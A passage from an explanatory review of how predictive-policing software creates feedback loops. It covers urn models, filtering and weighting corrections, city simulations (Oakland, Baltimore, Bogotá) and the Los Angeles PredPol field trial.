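| 0.01 | 0.99 | 96.9% | 40.2 points |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 43.3 points |

In the third row, about two-thirds of the records are reports even though the weights are equal, because reports arrive from both districts each day while the officer visits only one.

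Reports make up a larger share of ordinary police data than that. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* cites figures in which victims and witnesses account for around 80 percent of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene for about 6 percent. If reports and discoveries arrived in that proportion, A would settle at 57.2 percent, only half a point too high. This supports the defence PredPol's developers offered for burglary and car theft. Forecasts of drug offences, which the public seldom reports, are near the bottom of the table.

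When crime rates are equal, even a small number of reports changes the long-run result. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the example of an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one ball of the other colour at each draw. The share of each colour still converges to one half, regardless of the early draws. But the survey's formula for the difference between the two colours implies that halving the remaining imbalance takes more than $10^{150}$ times as many draws. A trickle of reports therefore removes lock-in in theory, but not within any period that matters to a police force.

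The calculation so far also assumes that people in both districts report the same proportion of offences. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people are more willing to report when they regard the police as just and legitimate. It also cites a study that found less willingness to report in poorer neighbourhoods, though a later analysis found this only among men. Suppose residents of A report half of all offences and residents of B report all of them. Reports alone would put A's share at 39.5 percent, although it has 56.7 percent of the crime. Adding discovered incidents with equal weight raises this to 44.1 percent. Here the feedback from patrols partly offsets the bias in the reports, so removing the feedback without correcting the reports would make the allocation worse.

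### Dropping records in proportion to patrols

Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering the officer's discoveries before they reach the software. If the officer had a 90 percent chance of going to A that day and a 10 percent chance of going to B, the filter drops an incident discovered in A with probability 0.9 and one discovered in B with probability 0.1. The software does not have to change, because the filter acts only on its input.

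For A to gain a record, the officer has to go there, discover an incident and have it survive the filter. The expected additions are therefore

$$\text{A: }x\cdot\lambda_A\cdot(1-x)\qquad\text{B: }(1-x)\cdot\lambda_B\cdot x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, which cancels in their ratio and leaves $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. New records therefore arrive in proportion to the true crime rates, regardless of where the officer has been patrolling. They move A's share of patrols toward $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, whether it starts above or below that value, and the share settles there.

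Suppose the officer finds two incidents on every visit to either district, and goes to A on 90 of 100 days and to B on the other 10. The officer finds 180 incidents in A and 20 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves 18 from each.

Survey statisticians solve the same problem by weighting. If a survey selects one in 100 rural households and one in 20 urban ones, each rural answer counts 100 times and each urban answer 20 times. This is inverse-probability weighting, and the resulting estimate of a total is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two statisticians who developed it. Ensign and colleagues connect their filter to it. Applied to patrols, each discovered incident counts $1/p$ times, where $p$ is the probability that the officer would visit the district that day. The expected weighted count per day is

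$$p\cdot\lambda\cdot\frac1p=\lambda$$

In the example, weighting turns A's 180 records into $180/0.9=200$ and B's 20 into $20/0.1=200$, the number the officer would have found in either district by going there every day. Weighting uses all 200 original records, while the filter discards 164 of them. But the filter leaves a list of whole incidents, which software such as PredPol can read without modification.

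This rule fails with more than two districts, because the factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both districts only when their patrol shares add up to 100 percent. For example, three districts with crime rates in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 should get 50, 33 and 17 percent of patrols. If the filter drops each incident with a probability equal to the district's own share, the first two districts settle at 60 and 40 percent and the third loses all its patrols. Keeping each incident with a probability proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the district's patrol probability, fixes this. The filter would keep every incident from the least-patrolled district, half of those from a district with twice its patrol probability, and so on. Each district's additions are then proportional to its crime rate, as they are under weighting.

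### The urn and PredPol simulations

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with Oakland data, described in the next section. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents (609) with the second-highest district (379) and with one that had only 7. They ran the urn 1,000 times, then replaced it with the PredPol algorithm and simulated 300 one-year runs.

In the simulations, the runaway loop occurred without the filter but not with it, and the filtered software could learn the true relative crime rates. The PredPol runs matter more than the urn runs because the proof does not cover PredPol's more complicated scoring. But those runs still used crime that the researchers had generated, and a simulated officer discovered it exactly as the model assumes. The simulations therefore show that the filter works in a second algorithm when the filter's assumptions are true, but they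 cannot show whether those assumptions are true of a police force.

The filter also works slowly when the starting records are very unequal, because it corrects only new incidents. With 609 and 379 records and the two Oakland rates, A's share of patrols on the average path falls from 61.6 to about 58.6 percent after 1,000 daily visits. Without the filter, it would rise to 70 percent. If the districts instead started with 609 and 7 records and both had three incidents per visit, A should get half the patrols. It would still have about 94 percent after a year and would need about three years to fall to 75 percent, because the officer rarely goes to B and the filter drops almost all new incidents from A. A force could shorten this by discarding or weighting its old records, but weighting requires knowing how likely patrols were to visit each district when officers made those records.

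### When the correction fails

The calculation requires patrols to be assigned at random with known probabilities, and deployed systems do not assign them that way. Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), explains that departments rank sites by forecast risk and choose as many from the top as they have officers to cover. In his example, a division with three patrol cars might cover three to six sites. The probability of a patrol is therefore 1 at the chosen sites and 0 everywhere else. The original filter would then drop every incident from the chosen sites and receive none from the others, so the software would learn nothing from patrols.

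The weighting should use the chance that an officer was actually present. The forecast alone does not give this chance, since officers in Los Angeles could choose when to visit the boxes. If the software estimates a 10 percent chance for a district but officers are there 20 percent of the time, weighting by the software's estimate will make crime there look twice as high as it is. Location data from patrol cars could help estimate the real figure.

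No weight can correct for a district that patrols never visit, because there are no records to weight. When the probability of a patrol is small but positive, the weighted estimate is right on average but unreliable in any particular year. At a probability of 1 percent, each discovered incident counts as 100. Suppose two districts each average two discoverable incidents a day, or 730 a year, with Poisson variation, and the officer goes to the first on 99 percent of days and to the second on 1 percent. The weighted estimate of the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 27 for the first district and about 466 for the second. In roughly one year out of 40, the officer would not visit the second district at all, and its estimate would be zero. Chance could therefore send too few patrols to the second district in one year and too many in another.

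The filter assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and if that assumption is wrong, more records won't fix the error. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but officers find or record 40 percent more incidents per visit in A. The filter then settles at $1.4/2.4$, or 58.3 percent, for A instead of 50 percent. It corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for differences in what they do there. Even with a perfect filter, the data would still contain the part of the racial gap in arrests that Chen and colleagues traced to arrests per hour of police time.

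Brantingham's account of how police learn of a burglary suggests that this error can lower or raise a neighbourhood's forecast. An officer who is biased against a group may play down a burglary when the victim belongs to it, for example by recording it as trespass, which lowers the forecast. The same officer may exaggerate an offence when the suspect belongs to the group, which raises the forecast.

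His account also shows why deciding which records to filter can be difficult. An officer may notice a forced door and knock, and the resident then confirms a burglary. The database may list this as a victim's complaint, but the record exists because a patrol passed the house. A filter that treats it as a reported incident will let the feedback through.

Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment*, simulated a case in which arrests depend on more than crime and patrols. They divided ten officers between two police beats over 100 periods. The first beat had less crime but a larger minority population, and the size of that population directly affected the arrest rate. An urn model that added balls for arrests sent too many officers to the first beat. They did not test the filter, but it would not have removed the error, because arrests per visit were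 already a biased measure of crime there.

### Whether patrols should match crime

The filter is meant to give a district with 57 percent of the crime 57 percent of the patrols. This rule is easy to state and leaves every district with some police presence, but it does not find the most offences. If each visit to A yields 3.69 incidents and each visit to B yields 2.82, the most productive plan is to send the officer to A every day. The unfiltered urn eventually does this, which is why May and Flournoy call the same behaviour optimal in a clinical trial, where a patient gains nothing from receiving the worse treatment. But residents of B do not benefit from an arrest in A the way a patient benefits from the better drug.

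The gain from concentrating patrols is also modest when the districts are similar. Patrolling the two Oakland districts in proportion to crime yields 3.31 incidents per day, about 10 percent fewer than sending everyone to A. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the difference is about 4 percent. The runaway allocation achieves this small gain by leaving almost half of all crime in a district without patrols.

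A force that wants to prevent crime should send an extra patrol where it would prevent the most offences, which depends on how offenders react as well as on how many offences there are. A district with a lot of domestic violence may benefit less from a passing patrol car than a quieter one with a few thefts from parked cars. Mashiat and colleagues judged allocations by how much "concerning" crime remained. When they added balls to their urn for crimes instead of arrests, the model assigned fewer officers to the beat with less crime than the best possible division would have. Even with accurate data on where crime happens, the rule for turning that data into patrols was wrong for that goal.

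*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that applies to any targeting of this kind. Targeting may reduce crime in the places police watch more but increase it in the places they watch less. Total crime could then rise if people under less surveillance respond more strongly to the change than people under more. The urn model cannot represent this because it fixes crime rates in advance.

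Other definitions of a fair allocation are based on an offender's chance of being caught rather than the number of officers. The proportional rule also equalises those chances if finds per offence rise in proportion to patrols per offence, but it does not under random stops. A force therefore has to choose a goal and a discovery model before deciding how to use the corrected records.

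## Simulations of the feedback loop in real cities

The urn model has two districts, one officer and crime rates that never change. To test whether the loop also forms across a whole city, researchers have run forecasting software on police records or survey data and simulated what patrols would find. They need to compare the forecasts with the true crime rate, but nobody knows it for any city. Each team therefore had to estimate or invent one, and that choice limits what its results can show.

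### Drug crime in Oakland

Most later work responds to Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which used records from Oakland, California, that are now more than fifteen years old. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health measures drug use without involving the police. They applied the survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents whose characteristics match the census, to estimate how many residents in each square of the city used illegal drugs.

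Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with population density, but the 2010 drug arrests in police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents had low incomes and were not white. Those areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. According to the survey, drug use was roughly equal across all these groups. Low-income households would also have received disproportionate police attention.

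The first run had no feedback loop, because patrols added nothing to the records. The algorithm reproduced the pattern of earlier policing. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to each day's recorded crimes in the squares flagged that day. The gap between the forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the first run. The 20 percent was an assumption, and it also limits the effect. A square flagged every day ends up with 1.2 times its original records, however long the simulation lasts, so this design cannot produce the complete takeover seen in the urn model.

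Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. HRDAG replied that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession, and cited research that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. The remaining third or so mostly concerned dealing, and users' home addresses are a poor guide to where dealing happens. Street dealing could explain some of the clustering, but it would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain a gap of 200 to one. HRDAG also corrected a simplification in the article by explaining that the data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, as well as arrests.

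PredPol had a different objection, in line with its advice to clients. It told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus conceded Lum and Isaac's point about drug records, but its objection does limit what their study shows about its customers, most of whom forecast other offences. The Markup also points out that the study did not examine any forecasts the company had supplied to police.

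### An invented city

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes two simulations in a fictitious city. The agency took some settings, such as rates of reporting to the police, from victim surveys. It invented the crimes, so it could vary one condition at a time. It assumed that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to be discovered.

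The first simulation had two districts with equal crime. When the software divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, an initial split of 20 and 80 percent stayed the same, much as the average does in the urn. The agency then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method that estimates the probability of each outcome by treating every piece of evidence as independent. With the same crime and initial split, one district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

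With Naive Bayes, one district ended up with every patrol even when the patrols began evenly divided. It was the first district in five of the ten repetitions and the second in the other five. Some repetitions took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. Logistic regression, another standard method, behaved the same way.

FRA attributes this to a tendency of machine-learning models to amplify small differences. An allocation rule has that effect if it gives the leading district a larger share of patrols than its share of the records. In a hypothetical example with two districts, records arrive in proportion to patrols, and the software allocates the next patrols in proportion to the square of each district's latest records. A district with 60 percent of the patrols gets 69 percent in the next round, then 84 percent and then 96 percent.

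Other runs varied how crimes were discovered. If residents of one district reported crimes more than twice as often, that district could receive most of the patrols even though it had slightly less crime. With no reports, patrols could end up in the district with less crime because its crimes were easier to see.

The second simulation was closer to actual predictive policing. It had 25 neighbourhoods and, like PredPol, used a model based on earthquake forecasting. The agency concentrated patrols in the five neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts. The true crime rate was the same everywhere, but five neighbourhoods started with 50 percent more recorded crime. After a year, forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the others, and this pattern lasted through the second year. Cleaning the historical data would not have been enough, because the software came to overestimate crime in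 the neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts even when the initial records matched true crime exactly.

The agency had some success with regularisation, a mathematical penalty that stops a model from making extreme forecasts. It stresses that its software assigned patrols automatically, whereas in a real force people would review the forecasts. The simulations show which conditions can produce a loop, but not how common those conditions are, because the city was invented.

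### Baltimore over 300 days

Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore, whose police began adopting predictive software around 2018. After removing crimes outside residential areas, they had 207,447 records. Their paper dates these to 2019–2022, although the simulation, which starts on 1 January 2019, also uses crimes from 2018. The records give the time, place and type of each crime, and the researchers treated them as a complete and accurate account of crime.

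They compared three ways of choosing where to send officers. One was a simplified version of PredPol. The other two used kernel density estimation (KDE), a common method of drawing hotspot maps that places a small smooth bump at each past crime and adds the bumps together. Short-term KDE used the past month of crimes and represented ordinary hot spots policing. Long-term KDE used about a year of crimes, to match the amount of data PredPol used.

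On the first day, the software had a full history of earlier crimes. Each day after that went as follows:

1. The software assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods.
2. The real crimes of that day took place.
3. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of noticing each crime in the same neighbourhood.
4. In half the settings, victims also reported each crime with probability 0.4, wherever the officers were.
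5. The software added the noticed and reported crimes to its history and lost all the others.

The researchers also ran the simulation on all crime types and on aggravated assaults alone. They combined these two sets of crimes with two numbers of officers and two reporting rules, which gave eight settings. They ran each setting 20 times for 300 days and averaged the results.

They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. They used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality between neighbourhoods. It is 0 if every neighbourhood gets the same and approaches 1 if one neighbourhood gets everything. They calculated it for the number of officers and for the number of officers relative to crime. The racial gap was the difference between the averages for mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods. They left out the three neighbourhoods where another group was the largest.

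PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and came second in the other. It had the least inequality between neighbourhoods in six settings, while short-term KDE had the most in all eight. PredPol also had the smallest racial gap in five settings when measured by share of officers, and in six when measured by officers relative to crime. On these averages, replacing ordinary hotspot maps with PredPol would have made policing in Baltimore more accurate and more even.

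An average over 300 days can hide a decline, however. On the last day, long-term KDE was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. PredPol's inequality between neighbourhoods grew in every setting:

| Settings, out of eight, in which the measure worsened over 300 days | PredPol | Short-term KDE | Long-term KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
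| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Long-term KDE may have been stable partly because of the simulation's design. The software started with a history of every recorded crime, and the incomplete records from the simulation diluted that history only gradually. Short-term KDE stopped using the original history within a month. A police force would not have a complete history to start from, so long-term KDE might perform worse in practice.

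### Which neighbourhoods gained patrols

PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they drifted towards White neighbourhoods when it used all crime types. Semsar and colleagues called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers was larger than its share of crime. With all crime types, most of the neighbourhoods PredPol over-policed most frequently were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, and the exceptions were Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill, which are both Black. With aggravated assaults, Downtown, which is mostly White, was over-policed most frequently, but the other nine neighbourhoods in the top ten were Black.

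Lum and Isaac's finding about Oakland drug crime therefore does not apply to every offence. The Baltimore researchers did not establish why all-crime forecasts moved towards White areas. One possible reason is that thefts, which far outnumber assaults in most cities, cluster in shopping and nightlife districts. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, even where the trend was towards White ones.

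The researchers found that wherever the racial gap narrowed, patrols were drifting towards the group that had started with less police attention. A longer simulation might therefore have shown the gap opening again in the other direction. For example, if Black neighbourhoods begin with two more officers per thousand crimes than White ones, and patrols drift steadily towards White neighbourhoods, the gap shrinks to zero and then grows again as White neighbourhoods get more officers per crime than Black ones.

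### How far the Baltimore results reach

Semsar and colleagues list several limitations. They assumed that the city's database contained every crime, although earlier policing and reporting had shaped which crimes it recorded. They used the same reporting probability for every offence and neighbourhood. Patrols in the simulation did not deter anyone, and officers were no more watchful in areas the software had flagged.

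The single reporting probability of 0.4 matters most for the assault settings. It is an average of national rates from a 2019 victim survey, weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes, and victims report aggravated assaults more often than that. With more reports, the software would have relied less on what patrols found, so the drift in those settings might have been slower.

The eight settings also share one city and the same 300 days, so they are not independent tests. Repeating each setting 20 times averages out luck in who notices or reports a crime, but the crimes are the same every time. Crime patterns also changed over the period, for example with the seasons. The researchers kept the simulation short partly because a longer one would have mixed the effect of feedback with these changes. A parallel run in which the software learned of every crime would have helped to separate the two.

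The assumed 50 percent chance of noticing a crime also affects the finding that more even patrols were more accurate. Suppose one neighbourhood has three crimes, another has two, and the police have two officers. Sending both officers to the first neighbourhood finds 2.25 crimes on average, and sending one to each finds 2.5. If each officer had only a 5 percent chance of noticing each crime, sending both to the first would find 0.29 crimes on average, and sending one to each would find 0.25. For offences that are hard to notice, fairness between neighbourhoods could therefore reduce accuracy.

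The 50 percent chance also makes feedback weaker than it would be for hidden offences, as the earlier calculations with ten patrols showed. Even under that favourable assumption, PredPol's inequality grew in every setting. The result is therefore more worrying for offences such as drug dealing, though the simulation did not test them separately.

### Using only victims' reports

A police force could break the loop by leaving crimes that officers discover themselves out of the software's data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this approach in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They used a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, because it was one of the few that measured crime and reporting separately for each district of a city. In the first half of 2014, the city's chamber of commerce asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been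 victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in two others.

Multiplying the two survey figures shows how reporting can reverse the ranking of districts. Usaquén had more victims per resident than Kennedy, but fewer reports:

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reports per 100 residents |
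|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 4.5 |

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and survey figures. They then deleted crimes at random so that each district kept only the share that would have been reported. They trained a self-exciting model, similar to PredPol's, on about four years of these reports. On each of the next 189 days, they marked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hotspots. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

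A model trained on every crime, reported or not, gave each district about the right number of hotspots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén an average of only 20 percent of the hotspots it should have had, and gave Kennedy 126 percent. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 0.73 expected crimes a day to become a hotspot, 2.7 times the 0.27 needed in Kennedy.

The neglected districts differed in wealth. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá, while Kennedy is working class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's low reporting rate may reflect its higher proportion of burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. They found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate, though they caution that other cities may differ.

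Patrols had no effect on crime or reporting in this simulation, so the errors did not grow over time. Using only victims' reports therefore removes the loop that comes from officers' discoveries, but it leaves an error that additional reports will not correct. Policing may also affect whether people report crimes. Research that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that people whom the police had stopped or approached were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were African American or poor. In Milwaukee, calls to the police fell, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Heavy or abusive policing could therefore reduce reports and make an area look safer than it is.

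### How much crime victims report

Reporting rates differ as much between offences as between districts. Akpinar and colleagues note that in the 2018 US victim survey, victims said they had reported 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults to the police, but only 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Software that combines these offences without adjusting for reporting will underweight places with many sexual assaults relative to places with many robberies.

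Chapman and colleagues compared police records in England and Wales with the national crime survey. The records covered an estimated 34 percent of thefts from vehicles, 23 percent of domestic burglaries and 15 percent of thefts from the person. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, because the missing crimes also include those that victims reported but the police did not record.

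The reasons people give for not reporting crimes suggest that police forces could raise some of these reporting rates. In an FRA survey, 25 percent of people who had not reported a burglary said one reason was that the police would do nothing, and 7 percent said they did not trust the police. The agency recommends building trust where reporting is low, since reports reach the software regardless of where patrols go. Building trust takes time, and for a while the increase in reporting would look like a rise in crime.

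Differences of this size are larger than any PredPol's defenders have tested. Semsar and colleagues recount that Brantingham removed between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes from a dataset to imitate officers who downgrade offences. He found that only substantial removals noticeably changed the model's parameters. In Bogotá, a district with a reporting rate of 13 percent loses about 60 percent of the reports it would have had at 33 percent. Small changes in the parameters could also change which areas rank highest, and patrols follow the ranking.

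### Correcting for unreported crime

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct each forecast by dividing it by the local reporting rate. The rates were the exact ones they had used to create the data. This brought the number of hotspots in most districts close to the right level, but the hotspots were often in the wrong squares. In Engativá, by one measure, the corrected forecasts were further from the full-data forecasts than the uncorrected ones were.

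The correction multiplies every square in a district by the same number, so it cannot restore any differences lost by chance between those squares. A square near the cut-off in the simulation had about 0.5 crimes a day, or 750 over the training period. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, the police would hear of about 98, with a random error of around 10 percent, which is enough to change the ranking of squares with similar amounts of crime.

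Part of that error arises because the researchers reduced each district's population to a fortieth of its real size to save computing time. With 40 times as many crimes, the random error in the long-run rate would be under 2 percent. Correcting by district may therefore work better in a real city than in the simulation, at least for places with steadily high crime.

Using real reporting rates would create a different problem, because nobody knows them exactly. Surveys usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened. Estimating rates for individual squares would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

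In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024), Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to estimate crime reporting rates without local surveys. Their neural network infers a rate for each census tract from eight characteristics, including poverty, unemployment and the share of residents who cannot speak English, and uses these rates to adjust its forecasts during training. The researchers tested it on property and violent crime from 2020 in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. Its forecasts were fairer but less accurate than those of models without the adjustment.

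The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. The four cities' data contain only recorded crimes, so a correct forecast of an unreported crime counts as an error. The inferred reporting rates could also be wrong. Research on the link between neighbourhood poverty and reporting is mixed. One study found a link for simple assault but none for robbery or aggravated assault. A network that assigns lower reporting rates to poor areas could raise their crime forecasts, and so the number of patrols sent there, without good reason.

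*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* has the more modest aim of flagging areas whose crime records diverge from those of their peers. A test published in November 2026 applied the method to 1,058 areas of Mexico City, using the hour, day and type of more than 1.8 million crimes. Changing the number of peers left the list of flagged areas almost the same, so the method is at least stable. It may be most useful for deciding where to conduct a victim survey.

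Even an accurate correction can fail if officers do not trust it. In an experiment reported in *All Cops Are Bayesian*, officers saw the number of reports and the reporting rate for each neighbourhood, and earned rewards for judging which had more crime. Their accuracy was 36 percentage points lower when they had to adjust for reporting rates, and a third of them ignored the rates. Recommendations from an algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve their judgements, because the officers who ignored reporting rates overrode them.

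### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model, because hotspots formed in their simulation even though the crime was random. Akpinar and colleagues trace the errors in Bogotá to differences in reporting. They found much the same errors when they replaced the self-exciting model with a moving average of past crime in each square.

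Neither study isolates the cause. Semsar and colleagues point out that Chapman's simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas. Even if the model had rated every area the same, ten would have received patrols and the rest none, so the hotspots could have come from the limited number of patrols. But when Chapman and colleagues ran the model on random crime, hotspots formed only if the patrols' findings were fed back into it.

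The Bogotá comparison is weak because its two models are similar. The self-exciting model and the moving average both score a square mainly by its past crimes, with recent ones counting more. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this similarity. Their result shows that switching between these two models does not help, but a very different model might have behaved differently.

FRA provides the clearest evidence that the choice of model affects where police are sent. Crime was equal across districts and both models started with the same patrols, but the proportional rule preserved the 20 to 80 split while naive Bayes sent all patrols to one district. In Baltimore, on all crime types, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed were White, while most of those that the two KDE methods over-policed were not. At least as a general rule, these results count against HRDAG's claim that any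 reasonable model would have made very similar predictions. The claim is more plausible for Oakland's drug records, where a difference of 200 to one would dominate almost any forecast.

The data also matter. In Baltimore, changing the crime types reversed the direction of PredPol's drift. Biased records are enough to misdirect patrols even if the patrols never affect the records, as in Bogotá. The error grows only if the patrols influence the records and the software responds strongly enough to those records. When the model alone causes the growth, it favours no particular community. In FRA's simulations with equal crime and equal patrols, each district ended up with all the patrols in half the runs. Historical records or differences in reporting can send the patrols to the same neighbourhood every time.

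None of these studies combined uneven reporting with patrols in a real city. FRA's two-district runs suggest that, as in the urn model, low reporting in the district with more crime can offset the tendency of patrols to concentrate there, while high reporting adds to it. A police force would need to know local reporting rates to tell which effect applies in its city.

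## Evidence from field trials and deployed systems

None of the field studies cited here tracked a predictive system long enough to see whether its forecasts drifted from the true crime rate. Researchers and reporters have mostly studied the steps of the feedback loop one at a time, such as whether officers follow the forecasts and whether arrests rise in the places where officers follow them.

### The Los Angeles trial

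Mohler and colleagues ran their randomised trial in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a police analyst and the algorithm independently produced maps of boxes to patrol, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps differed only in where the boxes were, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. After discarding days when the analyst was absent, the researchers had 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

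The researchers measured accuracy on forecasts that officers had not seen, so that patrols could not affect the result. In Southwest, 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles took place inside the algorithm's boxes and 2.1 percent inside the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 percent. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, where the researchers tested only accuracy, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst's.

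The trial's best-known result, a 7.4 percent fall in crime, comes from comparing the number of crimes each day with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues found that on algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

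Officers were assigned maps at random, but the time they spent in the boxes was not randomized. They went there when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with more crime. Shorter patrols would therefore coincide with more crime even if patrols prevented none.

Comparing algorithm days with analyst days directly avoids this problem and shows almost no difference. Police in Foothill recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 crimes a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The comparison is also with an analyst's patrols, which may have prevented some crime themselves.

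Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of the other five authors sat on its board of advisors. A trial by RAND, a research organisation without that stake, was less favourable. It tested a different place-based model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute.

### Arrests during the trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines arrests in the same trial. Across the three divisions combined, the algorithm made little difference to the number of arrests or the race of the people arrested. In Southwest, for example, Black people accounted for 66 percent of arrests on analyst days and 67 percent on algorithm days.

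Inside the boxes, the number of arrests roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for unequal numbers of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

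Officers spent only about 12 percent more time in the algorithm's boxes than in the analyst's, so extra patrol time cannot explain the doubling. Brantingham and colleagues concluded that the algorithm chose places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime did not rise. This is plausible, but the ratio is a weak test of whether officers were discovering more offences. If recorded crimes include offences that officers discovered, an extra drug arrest adds one to both counts.

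The researchers found no significant racial difference inside the boxes either. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 and arrests of Latino people from 25 to 44, while arrests of white people stayed at six. With so few white arrests, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also could not show whether arrests were fair to begin with, because the proportions would match if officers were equally biased on both kinds of day.

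The trial supports one step of the feedback loop, in that arrests moved to the places the algorithm chose. But few of those arrests could have influenced later forecasts, because the algorithm learned only from burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say their result may not hold for software that uses arrests or offences over which officers have discretion.

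### Why comparing days cannot reveal a slow loop

A feedback loop takes time to build up, but in the Los Angeles trial, algorithm days and analyst days drew on the same police database. If a patrol on an algorithm day produced an extra record, both the analyst and the algorithm could use it the next morning.

Suppose feedback had raised recorded crime in a division by 2 percent a month. After six months, recorded crime would have been about 13 percent higher on both algorithm days and analyst days. Because random assignment spreads the two kinds of day evenly over the period, feedback would have created no expected difference between them. The trial could therefore measure the effect of the algorithm's map on the day officers used it, but not the effect of a year of such maps on crime records.

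The design also weakened any feedback loop that might have formed. The algorithm directed patrols on only about half the days. On the other days an analyst chose the patrol boxes, and only about 9 percent of them matched the algorithm's boxes from the day before. The trial lasted five to eight months in each division, while the algorithm used a full year of records, so at first most of its data came from before the trial.

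Officers' memories of earlier forecasts could also have blurred the comparison. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) gave the example of an officer who concentrates on an area after seeing several forecasts for it. If an officer in Los Angeles did this, the algorithm would have influenced where that officer patrolled on analyst days too.

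To detect the feedback loop, a trial would need to assign each district to a single method for a year or more and keep the districts' records separate. It would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a repeated victim survey.

### The Pittsburgh experiment

Pittsburgh's police tried to avoid the feedback loop through their choice of data. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, forecast homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault because the police usually learn of these crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby.

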